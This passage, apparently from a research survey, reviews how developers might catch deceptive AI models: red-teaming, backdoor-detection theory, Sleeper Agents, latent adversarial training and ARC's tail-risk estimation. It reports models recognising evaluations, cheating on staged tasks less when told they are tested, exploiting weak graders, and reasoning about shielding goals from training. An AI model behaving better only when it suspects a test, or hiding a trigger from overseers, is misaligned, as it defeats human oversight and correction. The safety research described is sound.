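Christiano next replied that a red team only has to look a short time ahead. If developers retrain a model every morning, they only need cases that could occur before the next morning. Factors that nobody finds today can't trigger anything today, and once somebody publishes them, developers can include them in the next round. Daily retraining would have limited exposure to the published SHA-1 collision to about a day, whereas a model released in 2016 and never updated would still be vulnerable.

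This is a good answer for failures that people can survive, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because a single day may be enough to cause one. Somebody could also find the factors privately and show them to the model before the developers find out. A dishonest model might even prefer such a brief opportunity, since the next round of training could close it.

Christiano also wanted the red team to be more capable than the model. A more capable red team would notice and correct most ordinary clues before the model saw them, such as a staged email that is too tidy or a fictional company with no tax number. But it would need an implausibly large advantage to deal with the cryptographic examples. Finding the first SHA-1 collision took about 2⁶³ runs of the function, while checking one takes two, so the red team would need around 5 × 10¹⁸ times as much computation as the model. The ratio for RSA-2048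 is far larger. Even a thousandfold lead, which would be very expensive to maintain, would not be enough.

To stage convincing cases, a red team needs to know how training differs from deployment. Hubinger noted that this knowledge could also help a dishonest model choose when to misbehave, which is a particular worry in schemes where versions of one model act as both the red team and the agent.

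### Looking for the search itself

Christiano's remaining reply was to check whether the model is looking for signs of a test. The model in the RSA example has to check every input for the factors, even during training, when they never appear. If developers could see it multiplying pairs of numbers and comparing the results with RSA-2048, they would have good reason to worry, even though they could not produce an input that makes it misbehave.

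However, an honest model may make similar checks. An invoice system has to check whether a message is genuine, and a good assistant should notice when a story doesn't make sense. Developers would have to find out what the model does with its conclusion. Refusing to pay an invoice because it seems fake is part of the model's job. But if the model behaves better whenever it thinks a case is fake, developers can learn little from those cases about how it would behave on real ones.

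I think this is the most promising reply for conditions a red team cannot produce, because it does not require anyone to produce them.

 Whether it can work depends on how well a model's internal workings can conceal such a check.

### A game about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a mathematical version of this question. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect by examining the model alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave the defender an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The game has four steps:

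1. The attacker chooses how often each input occurs, and picks an ordinary function f from a known class. The function answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other random inputs.

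The random draw is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. In both cases the defender would see a normal function and an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

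The defender can win by learning what the function would normally output. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and f* differs from f on one input in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. About 18% of such samples will include an input on which the attacker changed the function's output, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender raises the alarm. This strategy provably has a better than 99.9% chance of winning.

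A rarer trigger is therefore harder for a red team to find in advance but easier for this defender to recognise when it appears, because a function that breaks its usual pattern on so few inputs must be strange.

### What an efficient defender can do

The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. They also found a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a setting where programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

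Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to an answer at the end of a branch. If a tree has at most 1,000 branches and all inputs are equally common, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a branch with 30 or more tests, since each such branch receives at most one input in 2³⁰.

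Now suppose the attacker can change the tree's output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger's branches in f and f* had fewer than 60 questions between them, the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The branch in f is almost certainly shorter than 30, because the trigger was a random input, so the branch in f* must be longer than 30. The defender only has to count the questions on an input's branch and reject the input if there are 30 or more, without running the tree on any other input.

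Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. They had few other examples. For logical formulas, one natural idea is to look for combinations of values inside the formula that would be very unlikely on a random input. Thomas Read found a formula with a single trigger that defeats this approach, because every combination of values at every step occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs.

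Their negative result concerns circuits, a class broad enough to include any reasonably short computation. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, then reverses the answer on the trigger. Next, the attacker removes the information about the original answer from the key and scrambles the program so that its code does not reveal which input is special. Even with the complete program and the trigger in hand, the defender has no efficient way to recognize the trigger noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The proof relies on two assumptions from cryptography: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled efficiently in this way.

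### From backdoors to deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function f stands for a fully cooperative model, f* for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

In the RSA example, a red team would need the factors before release. A defender who monitors the model in use only has to notice that the model is processing the factors unusually when they arrive, and stop it before it acts. Christiano's distinguisher had a similar role but examined only the input. A mechanistic defence also examines the model.

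The analogy fails because a deceptive model doesn't have to use a trigger that someone else picked at random. Its trigger would come from its architecture and training data, and might be especially hard to detect. The learning strategy, which trains new models on the suspect model's answers and lets them vote, has a further weakness. If training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again, and the voting models might all share the same trigger.

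For this reason, Christiano and colleagues had more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the process by which a model decides whether it is in training. The result about circuits rules out an efficient method that works for every possible program, but leaves open one that works for the models people actually train. They considered it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained model may be hard to read for more mundane reasons. Developers also know the model's whole training history. In the circuit example, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger.

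### Adversarial training against a planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes hidden bad behaviour from language models. They trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared and normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the hidden behaviour.

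This can happen when a red team finds near misses. Suppose a model misbehaves on a certain phrase and also on a few similar ones, because it learned the phrase imprecisely. The red team finds the similar phrases, and developers train the model to behave well on them. The model could learn to behave well in general, or it could learn to misbehave only on the exact phrase. Either outcome would fit the training data, and the red team would find nothing more.

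The experiment is directly relevant to adversarial synthesis, which also involves searching for cases near the boundary of bad behaviour. It shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden condition. It doesn't show that models acquire such conditions on their own, because the researchers put this one in the model themselves.

### Models that notice evaluations

Evidence from 2026 shows that models now often recognise tests without being told. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

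OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, as one of its main findings, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar scores on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the finding and argues that similar scores are bad news if the tests are becoming more misleading. He expects later Astra models to be aware of evaluations all the time unless OpenAI changes course. That forecast goes beyond the finding, but the concern about scores is sound, because a score from a model that recognises more of its tests is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

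Recognising a test does not always lead a model to behave better. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions. By the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, some models reasoned about their tests so elaborately that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training, or in an evaluation at all. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal to inspect what a model is looking for, because the researchers could not settle what the model thought even by reading its reasoning.

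*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how much models' behaviour can change when they believe they are being tested. The models worked on a staged task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
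|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who tested only with the added line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of almost five, but would have been nearly right about Fable 5.1, the version just before it.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of staged tasks, where it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws by accident, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. This suggests that it had become better at avoiding obvious traps more than it had become honest. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison in the table comes from a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. Announcing a test is also different from leaving a model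 to discover one.

These findings support the claim that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They provide less evidence about features that nobody can fake, and no experiment here shows a model changing its behaviour only when it sees something like the factors of RSA-2048. A fictional scenario or an obvious trap is a fault in the test that a better synthesizer or red team could correct. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, already avoids many such faults.

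A deceptive model would also need to understand that its behaviour in training affects what it becomes. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports this kind of reasoning in transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did so unprompted, and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

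In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. It used the possibility of training as a reason to behave well. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, by behaving well in training and pursuing them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

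They want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. Adversarial synthesis makes this more pressing, because every case it generates is used for training. A model that reasons in this way and recognises that a case is artificial has a reason to give the answer that will leave its goals unchanged.

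## Methods that do not need a concrete failing input

In February 2018 Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and interpretability as ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures. He had invented none of them and described himself as an outsider to all three fields. Adversarial training normally needs an input on which the model fails, but a dangerous input may be too rare to find or impossible to produce, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's task easier, most of which let it succeed without producing a real input.

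### Verification as an easier search

Verification means proving that a system never behaves badly on any input. Christiano saw two obstacles. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard to find, and nobody can write down a mathematical definition of catastrophic behaviour for the proof to use. He thought the first obstacle might be manageable if developers trained the network to be easy to verify and only tried to prove an undemanding property that the network satisfied by a wide margin.

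He had three ideas for the missing definition and found none of them satisfactory on its own. Developers could use a trusted model of the overseer, which could be much slower than the system itself because they would need it only during verification. They could also build up the definition by amplification. Many copies of a trusted model of one person would form a trusted model of a better overseer, which would serve as the definition for the next system. Someone would still have to supply the first trusted model, though perhaps only for a narrow range of questions.

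The remaining idea treats verification as the dual of adversarial search, a second problem whose solutions limit what the search can achieve. The adversary looks for one bad input. A proof that none exists could show that the model handles every input well, one by one, but it would be exponentially long. A much shorter proof may be possible if the adversary is given more freedom than it really has, because one calculation can then rule out many attacks at once.

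Suppose a payment system calculates the most it will pay, in thousands of euros, by adding two internal numbers, a = 5x and b = 5 − 5x. Here x is a feature of the invoice that lies between 0 and 1, so the real total is always 5. If an adversary can instead set a and b separately, each to any value from 0 to 5, it can reach a total of at most 10. If a catastrophe means paying over €12,000, this proves that no invoice can cause one, without testing any value of x.

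If the threshold is €8,000, the adversary wins by setting both numbers to 5, although no invoice could produce both values. Developers then have to find a tighter proof or retrain the system until even this impossible attack fails.

Christiano hoped that developers could extend a judge of catastrophes to cover such impossible attacks and train an adversary against it, without writing down a definition. He noted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a traditional proof.

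### Training on failures found by interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network reaches its outputs by studying its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Christiano illustrated the possible benefit with a variant of his story about aliens who breed people to solve problems. The people pass every test, but if the aliens could read their thoughts, the aliens might discover that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise.

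He thought interpretability was much more likely to reveal malign failures than honest mistakes. Training makes a network capable only by improving what it does on the training data. A malign failure uses that capability for an unintended goal, so it has to rely on parts of the network that were already active in training. Researchers can study those parts on ordinary data, but an honest mistake may come from a part that has rarely been active.

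Interpretability can also help an adversary decide where to search, and it can widen what counts as a successful attack. The adversary might succeed by getting the model to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances, even if the model does nothing wrong in the current ones. Christiano expected that understanding a model deeply would take an overseer much smarter than the model, and he again hoped amplification would provide one.

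Once developers understand a failure, they can synthesise data and train on it, as in adversarial data synthesis. Christiano warned that this puts much more stress on the interpretability methods. After many rounds, training may have removed the failures that people can understand and left the ones they can't.

Suppose four out of five changes that make a warning disappear repair the underlying fault, and the fifth only hides it. After ten warnings, the chance that every fault was repaired is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Christiano therefore advised developers to train on such failures only if they had great confidence in their methods. If they were at all unsure, they should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

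### Shah's objection

Shah agreed that all three techniques could remove some failures, but saw no strong argument that they would remove all of them. An adversary with enough extra information might find every way a system could fail, but it would be much harder for developers to know that it had.

He also thought verification would require a lot of resources. Most methods depend on being able to check the definition of bad behaviour quickly and as often as needed, but here each check requires an overseer's judgment. Christiano answered that if running the overseer takes only somewhat more resources than running the model, the resources needed for verification should also increase only somewhat.

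Shah then suggested that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano was not convinced. He argued that verification may add few consultations if the desired behaviour uses almost all of a model's capacity and the safety property is so easy to satisfy that any model is close to one that does. Shah accepted that the extra consultations were not a clear obstruction.

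In their exchange about interpretability, Shah first thought Christiano was assuming that a model would not behave intelligently outside its training data. Christiano explained that he meant only that any intelligent part of the model must do something useful during training, which Shah found clearer. These replies make the techniques look more feasible, but they don't include the argument Shah wanted, that nothing had been missed.

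### Describing an input instead of producing it

In a 2019 update of the essay, Christiano proposed that the adversary could describe a dangerous situation when it couldn't produce one. He called such a description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "The message contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Adversarial training with pseudo-inputs later became known as relaxed adversarial training, because it relaxes the requirement to find a real input.

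Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two requirements:

- A model can still fairly easily avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary can easily find one.

The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", which every model would fail by definition. The second rules out a set of descriptions so narrow that it might miss the real danger.

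Christiano wanted a standard of acceptable behaviour that would not make a hard task much harder, and he wanted people to be able to be happy with any model that always met it and earned a high average reward. An assistant can make mistakes, or even do nothing useful, and still behave acceptably.

Hubinger expressed the idea mathematically in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He started from a version in which an amplified copy of the model proposes a pseudo-input and then decides whether the model would behave unacceptably on it. The penalty in training is 1 if it would and 0 otherwise, so a situation that will almost certainly never happen counts as much as a common one. Hubinger replaced this with the product

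P(α) × P(C | α),

where α is the description, P(α) is the probability that an input in use fits it, and P(C | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does.

Suppose an adversary examines an AI system that pays invoices, with these invented numbers:

| Description | Probability of such a message | Probability of unacceptable behaviour in response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
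| The supplier changed its name this week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| The message contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 90 in 100 million |
| The message would make the system steal money | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 100 in 100 million |

The second description produces a penalty 90 times as large as the first does, although the situation it describes is a thousand times rarer. Training can't affect whether somebody publishes the factors, so it can lower the penalty only by changing how the system would respond. This works only if the overseer can tell from the system's internal workings that the system would probably misbehave.

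The third description has the largest penalty and is the least helpful. It covers every way the system might steal, so its probability is the same risk that developers set out to estimate. Hubinger allowed such descriptions, and pointed out that his version moves much of the work from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities. A specific description is useful because it gives the estimator something to check.

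### When a model helps to inspect itself

Hubinger's scheme builds the overseer from copies of the model it oversees. If the model is already deceptive, the copies may help hide the deception. Hubinger suggested using an older version that developers trust as the overseer, and checking often enough that no new version has time to learn to deceive the older one. If a check finds a problem, developers can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, halving the range each time. With 1,000 versions, this takes about ten checks. They then change the training from just before that point.

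The overseer should start out uncertain and remain so unless it can see how the model works. It then penalizes any model it can't understand, even if it hasn't found a particular failure. This makes the scheme harder to fool, but it also penalizes harmless models that the overseer can't understand. Training therefore has to be able to find a capable model that is acceptable and that the overseer can verify is acceptable. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and he saw little chance that the approach would work if no method could make models transparent enough.

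He described three ways to make a model more transparent. Researchers can inspect it after training, reward it for being understandable during training, or design its architecture so that different parts have known roles. For example, if a model had a separate part for its objective, the overseer could check that part directly. Another option is to train a model only to make predictions and have a person use its knowledge to choose actions.

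One reader questioned whether a purely predictive model would have no objectives. To predict how Apple's share price will react to a new phone, a very accurate model might have to search for solutions to the engineering problems Apple's staff are working on. It would then contain a search process even though nobody had asked it to pursue a goal.

Another reader worried that a penalty based on the overseer's verdict would teach the model to satisfy the overseer without actually being acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped to avoid its worst form by using the verdict to enforce an easily checked condition that rules out deception before it develops. The overseer would then have to handle a model that accidentally overfit to the test, but not one that was trying to fool it. This division is reasonable, but it depends on finding such a condition.

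### Attacking the activations

Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation. The adversary could then test for a rule about RSA-2048 without knowing the factors, by switching on the activity they would cause. It is hard to decide how much control to allow. The adversary should be able to produce every failure that could happen naturally, but if it controls everything, it can make even a sound model fail.

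Latent adversarial training is a practical form of this idea. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version for language models. Each training example consists of a request x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The network's earlier layers, f, turn the request into activations, and its later layers, g, turn these into a reply. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations, and training solves

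min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, and L is a loss that is high when the model gives a reply a low probability. The adversary chooses a perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely than the harmless one, and training then adjusts θ to make the harmless reply the more likely one with that perturbation in place.

A common choice for L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Suppose the adversary finds a perturbation that gives a short harmless reply a probability of 10% and a harmful one 40%. The expression is then 2.30 − 0.92 = 1.38. If training changes the probabilities to 80% and 1%, the expression falls to 0.22 − 4.61 = −4.39.

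The adversary in this version takes 16 steps to improve each perturbation, whose length must stay below 6. It acts on the embedding layer and on layers 8, 16 and 24. Training lasts 500 steps.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026) uses a version of this method to train three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters not to leak protected information. It perturbs each network at four places, roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through its depth. The adversary takes 8 steps and may use a perturbation of length 2. Training lasts only 60 steps and adjusts a set of added parameters about 2.1% as large as the original model, which stays unchanged.

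The training objective in this version has four parts. The model has to answer safely without a perturbation, give the leak a low probability under the worst perturbation, keep answering harmless requests normally, and stay close to the original model's behaviour. Without the last two parts, a model could become safe by refusing or garbling everything.

Perturbing activations at random is an alternative that takes less compute. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) does this in selected layers for 20 training steps, teaching the model to give its original reply despite the perturbation. It then blends the trained model with the original to preserve the original's general abilities.

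Random perturbations are much less effective than adversarial ones at finding bad behaviour. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random perturbation of length 2 typically moves the activations by only about 2/√4,096, or 0.03, in any one direction. If a single direction triggers the bad behaviour, an adversary can move them by the full 2 in that direction.

Neither method requires developers to know which input would cause a failure. But the adversarial versions described here need examples of the harmful output, so they work better against a known danger, such as leaking a password, than against a catastrophic plan nobody has imagined. The adversary may also be unable to trigger a hidden rule. One reader of Hubinger's essay pointed out that a model could implement its rule about RSA-2048 in such a scrambled form that only a very large change to the model's internals would trigger it.

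### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out to calculate the probability of a failure instead of looking for an example in any form. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant, M, that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector, C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. If D describes how often a red team would come up with each possible project, the goal is to estimate

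P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D.

A red team that has never found a catastrophic input may still have a small chance of finding one on its next attempt. Similarly, a deceptive model that recognises almost every test will probably still miss one occasionally, while a well-meaning model is very unlikely to design a doomsday device by accident. ARC argues that rough estimates of these small probabilities could therefore be enough to tell the two apart. If the estimates are 10⁻¹² for one model and 10⁻³⁰ for another, the first is clearly more suspicious even if both figures are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

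ARC gives a simple example of how such an estimate might work. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only if an action scores too high in 20 different ways at once, and researchers find a feature of the model that causes each high score. If each feature is active on 1 in 100 inputs, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

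The result depends heavily on the features being independent. If one hidden decision switches on all 20, the chance that they are all active is 1 in 100 instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. A deceptive model's decision to cause harm might link the features in this way, so an estimator would have to find the common cause.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC estimates such probabilities for a whole network by treating the model and the detector as one series of layers. It starts with a description of how the inputs vary, uses that to estimate how the first layer's activations vary, and repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the detector's output.

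In the simplest version, every description is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, over many variables. It records each activation's average, how much each activation varies, and how each pair varies together. A layer's output is usually not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with the Gaussian that has the same averages and variation.

A single step shows the risk of this approximation. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. Suppose the input to such a unit follows a Gaussian with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output above 4 would be catastrophic. The true probability of such an output is about 1 in 32,000. The unit's output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a Gaussian with these values gives a probability of about 1 in 3 billion. The approximation describes typical outputs well enough but underestimates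 the probability of catastrophe by a factor of about 90,000.

A second version describes the activations as a sum of features that vary independently. Researchers often learn such features from examples, but if no example contains a catastrophe, they may never learn the feature that predicts one. ARC instead calculates each layer's features from those of the previous layer, which could in principle reveal very rare events. But the features are still chosen to describe normal behaviour well. A feature that measures how lethal an action would be might hardly improve that description, and finding a measure of accuracy that accounts for such features remained one of ARC's main open questions.

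Developers could use these estimates in relaxed adversarial training, where an adversary chooses a distribution of inputs with high estimated risk and training lowers that risk. However, ARC reported that its methods had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling, which tests dangerous inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

ARC also considered the approach of describing one layer at a time fundamentally flawed. Suppose the first layer passes on an input x together with h(x), the result of a complicated yes-or-no calculation that gives "yes" half the time. The second layer repeats the calculation and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But by the second layer, the method no longer has any information about how the first result was calculated, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips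 and estimates 50%.

Even a perfect estimator would leave two further difficulties. If the detector is a weaker AI that can't recognise some catastrophes, a deceptive model could cause them and still receive a low estimate. The model might also have information about an opportunity for catastrophe that the red team has not thought of. ARC hopes to include all of the model's knowledge about future inputs in the estimate, which is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge.

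### A narrower goal: matching random sampling

ARC has since concentrated on a problem that is easier to test. *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that researchers can always find a "mechanistic" method that estimates a network's behaviour at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. An ARC researcher explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that "mechanistic" has no precise definition yet, but roughly means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

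The essay illustrates the difference with prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. The goal is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If a researcher checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, the total is 60. A researcher who estimates by sampling assumes that the rest are similar and gets an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06.

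A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that both scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The researcher then learns nothing from the 1,000 results about the other numbers, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is within 0.0001 of zero, so this estimate is far better. The estimate would be bad if the scores followed a pattern that the researcher had missed. ARC holds that any such pattern has an explanation, which a good estimator could use once somebody found it.

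ARC has shown that the principle works for one simple kind of network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a joint project with Christiano, concerns multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. The connection strengths are random, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network. For wide networks, which have many units per layer, it is more accurate than sampling in both theory and practice.

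The method is similar to the Gaussian one, but besides averages and variation it can track further quantities called cumulants, which describe features such as lopsidedness. Including more of them usually improves the estimate but takes more computation. A comment on *ARC progress update* noted that many of the sums involved never formally converge, so adding terms may stop helping at very high precision.

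ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For example, suppose three conditions each rule out one in eight of the possible cases. If the conditions were independent, (7/8)³, or 67%, of cases would satisfy all three. For one such set over five yes-or-no variables, the true share is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving ARC's methods for random networks.

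### From average behaviour to rare catastrophes

A method that estimates averages better than sampling does may still be useless for catastrophes. ARC usually judges an estimate by its mean squared error for a given amount of computing, as its *AlgZoo* explains. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock to illustrate a problem with applying this measure to rare events.

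Suppose a lock opens on one combination in a million. Guessing that a random combination has zero probability of opening it gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹². With N random attempts, the expected squared error of sampling is about 10⁻⁶/N, so sampling needs a million attempts to match the guess. An estimator could therefore have a lower squared error than sampling and still assign a dangerous model zero probability of causing a catastrophe. For catastrophes, ARC needs estimates that can distinguish one in a million from zero.

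The other large gap is between random networks and trained ones. ARC has made some progress on trained two-layer networks, but according to the conclusion of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the main method does not yet extend to trained networks. Training creates structure that random networks lack, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure.

ARC's plan is to watch the network throughout training and record new structure as it appears. The estimator would use these records to calculate the risk of catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The work on backdoors showed that a finished program can be so scrambled that nobody can efficiently work out what is hidden in it. ARC would monitor training because someone who watched the program develop may have the missing information.

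Nobody yet knows what form these records should take. In its essay, ARC suggests a series of programs that each reproduce the network. For AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, the shortest program might contain only the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training. It would explain a great deal about the network but take as long to run as the original training, so the series would also include longer programs that run faster.

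The estimator also has to handle real inputs, which don't follow a simple formula. ARC is willing to learn about these from samples, because reasoning about a network can't reveal how often people ask for homework help, and because the world, unlike the model, hasn't been trained to look good to its overseers. This distinction makes sense for ordinary requests, but some users will deliberately search for inputs that cause harm, and past samples may be of little help in predicting what they will try next.

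If all this worked, it would come closer than the 2018 techniques to what Shah asked for, because the estimate would include failures that nobody had found or described. It would still be a careful estimate rather than a proof, and it would cover only the inputs and the definition of catastrophe that developers gave it. According to the essay, ARC has recently spent very little time on how to define catastrophe. On the question of structure, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the essay says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

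## What experiments with generated hard cases have found

ARC's main method does not yet extend to trained networks, so most of the practical evidence comes from researchers who produce hard cases, run a model on them, and sometimes train it on the failures. They have found failures with little effort, and training on generated cases usually reduces further failures of the same kind, but it is much less certain whether it reduces other kinds.

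### Early automated searches

In their 2018 experiment with a simulated humanoid robot, Uesato and colleagues compared their learned adversary with a simpler one that replayed the starting positions of falls from training. The simpler adversary was faster than random testing but typically needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. The learned adversary was about 300 times faster still. It used a model trained on those earlier falls to predict which new starting positions would be hard.

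The model could help find failures even when its predicted failure rates were wrong, as long as it ranked riskier positions higher. If it predicted a 40% chance of a fall from one position and 10% from another, when the true figures were 0.4% and 0.1%, the search would still test the worse position first. Uesato and colleagues suggested retraining agents on the failures, but their experiments were about finding failures and estimating how often they occur.

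Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the adversary in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive answers. When reinforcement learning rewarded the question-writer for offensive answers, over 40% of its questions drew them, but most of those questions were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Rewarding an adversary for each success doesn't encourage it to look for a second weakness while the first still works.

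In that experiment, a program could judge the answers. Christiano wanted to know whether adversarial training also works for failures that only people can reliably recognise.

### Christiano's reasons for the Redwood project

In August 2021 Redwood Research began trying to make a language model continue short pieces of fiction without ever describing a character being injured. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano disclosed that he might be biased in the project's favour because he had proposed it and sat on Redwood's board.

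Christiano described two main sources of risk from AI. A system might do something terrible that people could not recognise until it was too late, or it might behave well in training and turn against people after deployment. He spent most of his time on the first problem. Adversarial training was a leading candidate for solving the second, provided the first was solved, because overseers who can recognise a terrible action can also recognise it in a simulation, where it does no harm.

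Christiano thought that avoiding injuries in stories was a surprisingly good analogy for preventing catastrophic behaviour by a powerful AI system. An obvious injury is easy to recognise, so a model should be able to do it without learning much about the world, and it is similarly easy to recognise that one should not kill everybody. The difficulty in both cases is that a model still fails in rare cases after ordinary training. Redwood also had no exact definition of an injury and had to rely on expensive human judgments, as the overseers of a powerful system would.

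He hoped for 10 to 30 "nines" of reliability. Ten nines means a success rate of 99.99999999%, or one failure in 10 billion cases. He would accept many false alarms to achieve this, because most inputs are obviously safe and a model can be cautious about the rest.

Christiano also wanted AI companies to learn how to do this work before they urgently needed it. He imagined large "adversarial evaluation departments" that would try very hard to get a model to cause harm deliberately or hide its abilities. They could use implausible situations and switch off the usual safeguards. When a reader asked whether this could happen within ten years, he said he thought teams of 20 or more at leading companies were pretty realistic.

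Christiano saw a deep difference between the injury-classifier project and the problem he cared about. A classifier that lets an injury through has made a mistake and isn't trying to avoid the red team, whereas a deceptive model would be waiting for a good opportunity. He guessed that this made the project about half as useful, not a hundred times less useful. That guess now looks generous, given the evidence that models recognise tests.

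### The task and the attack tool

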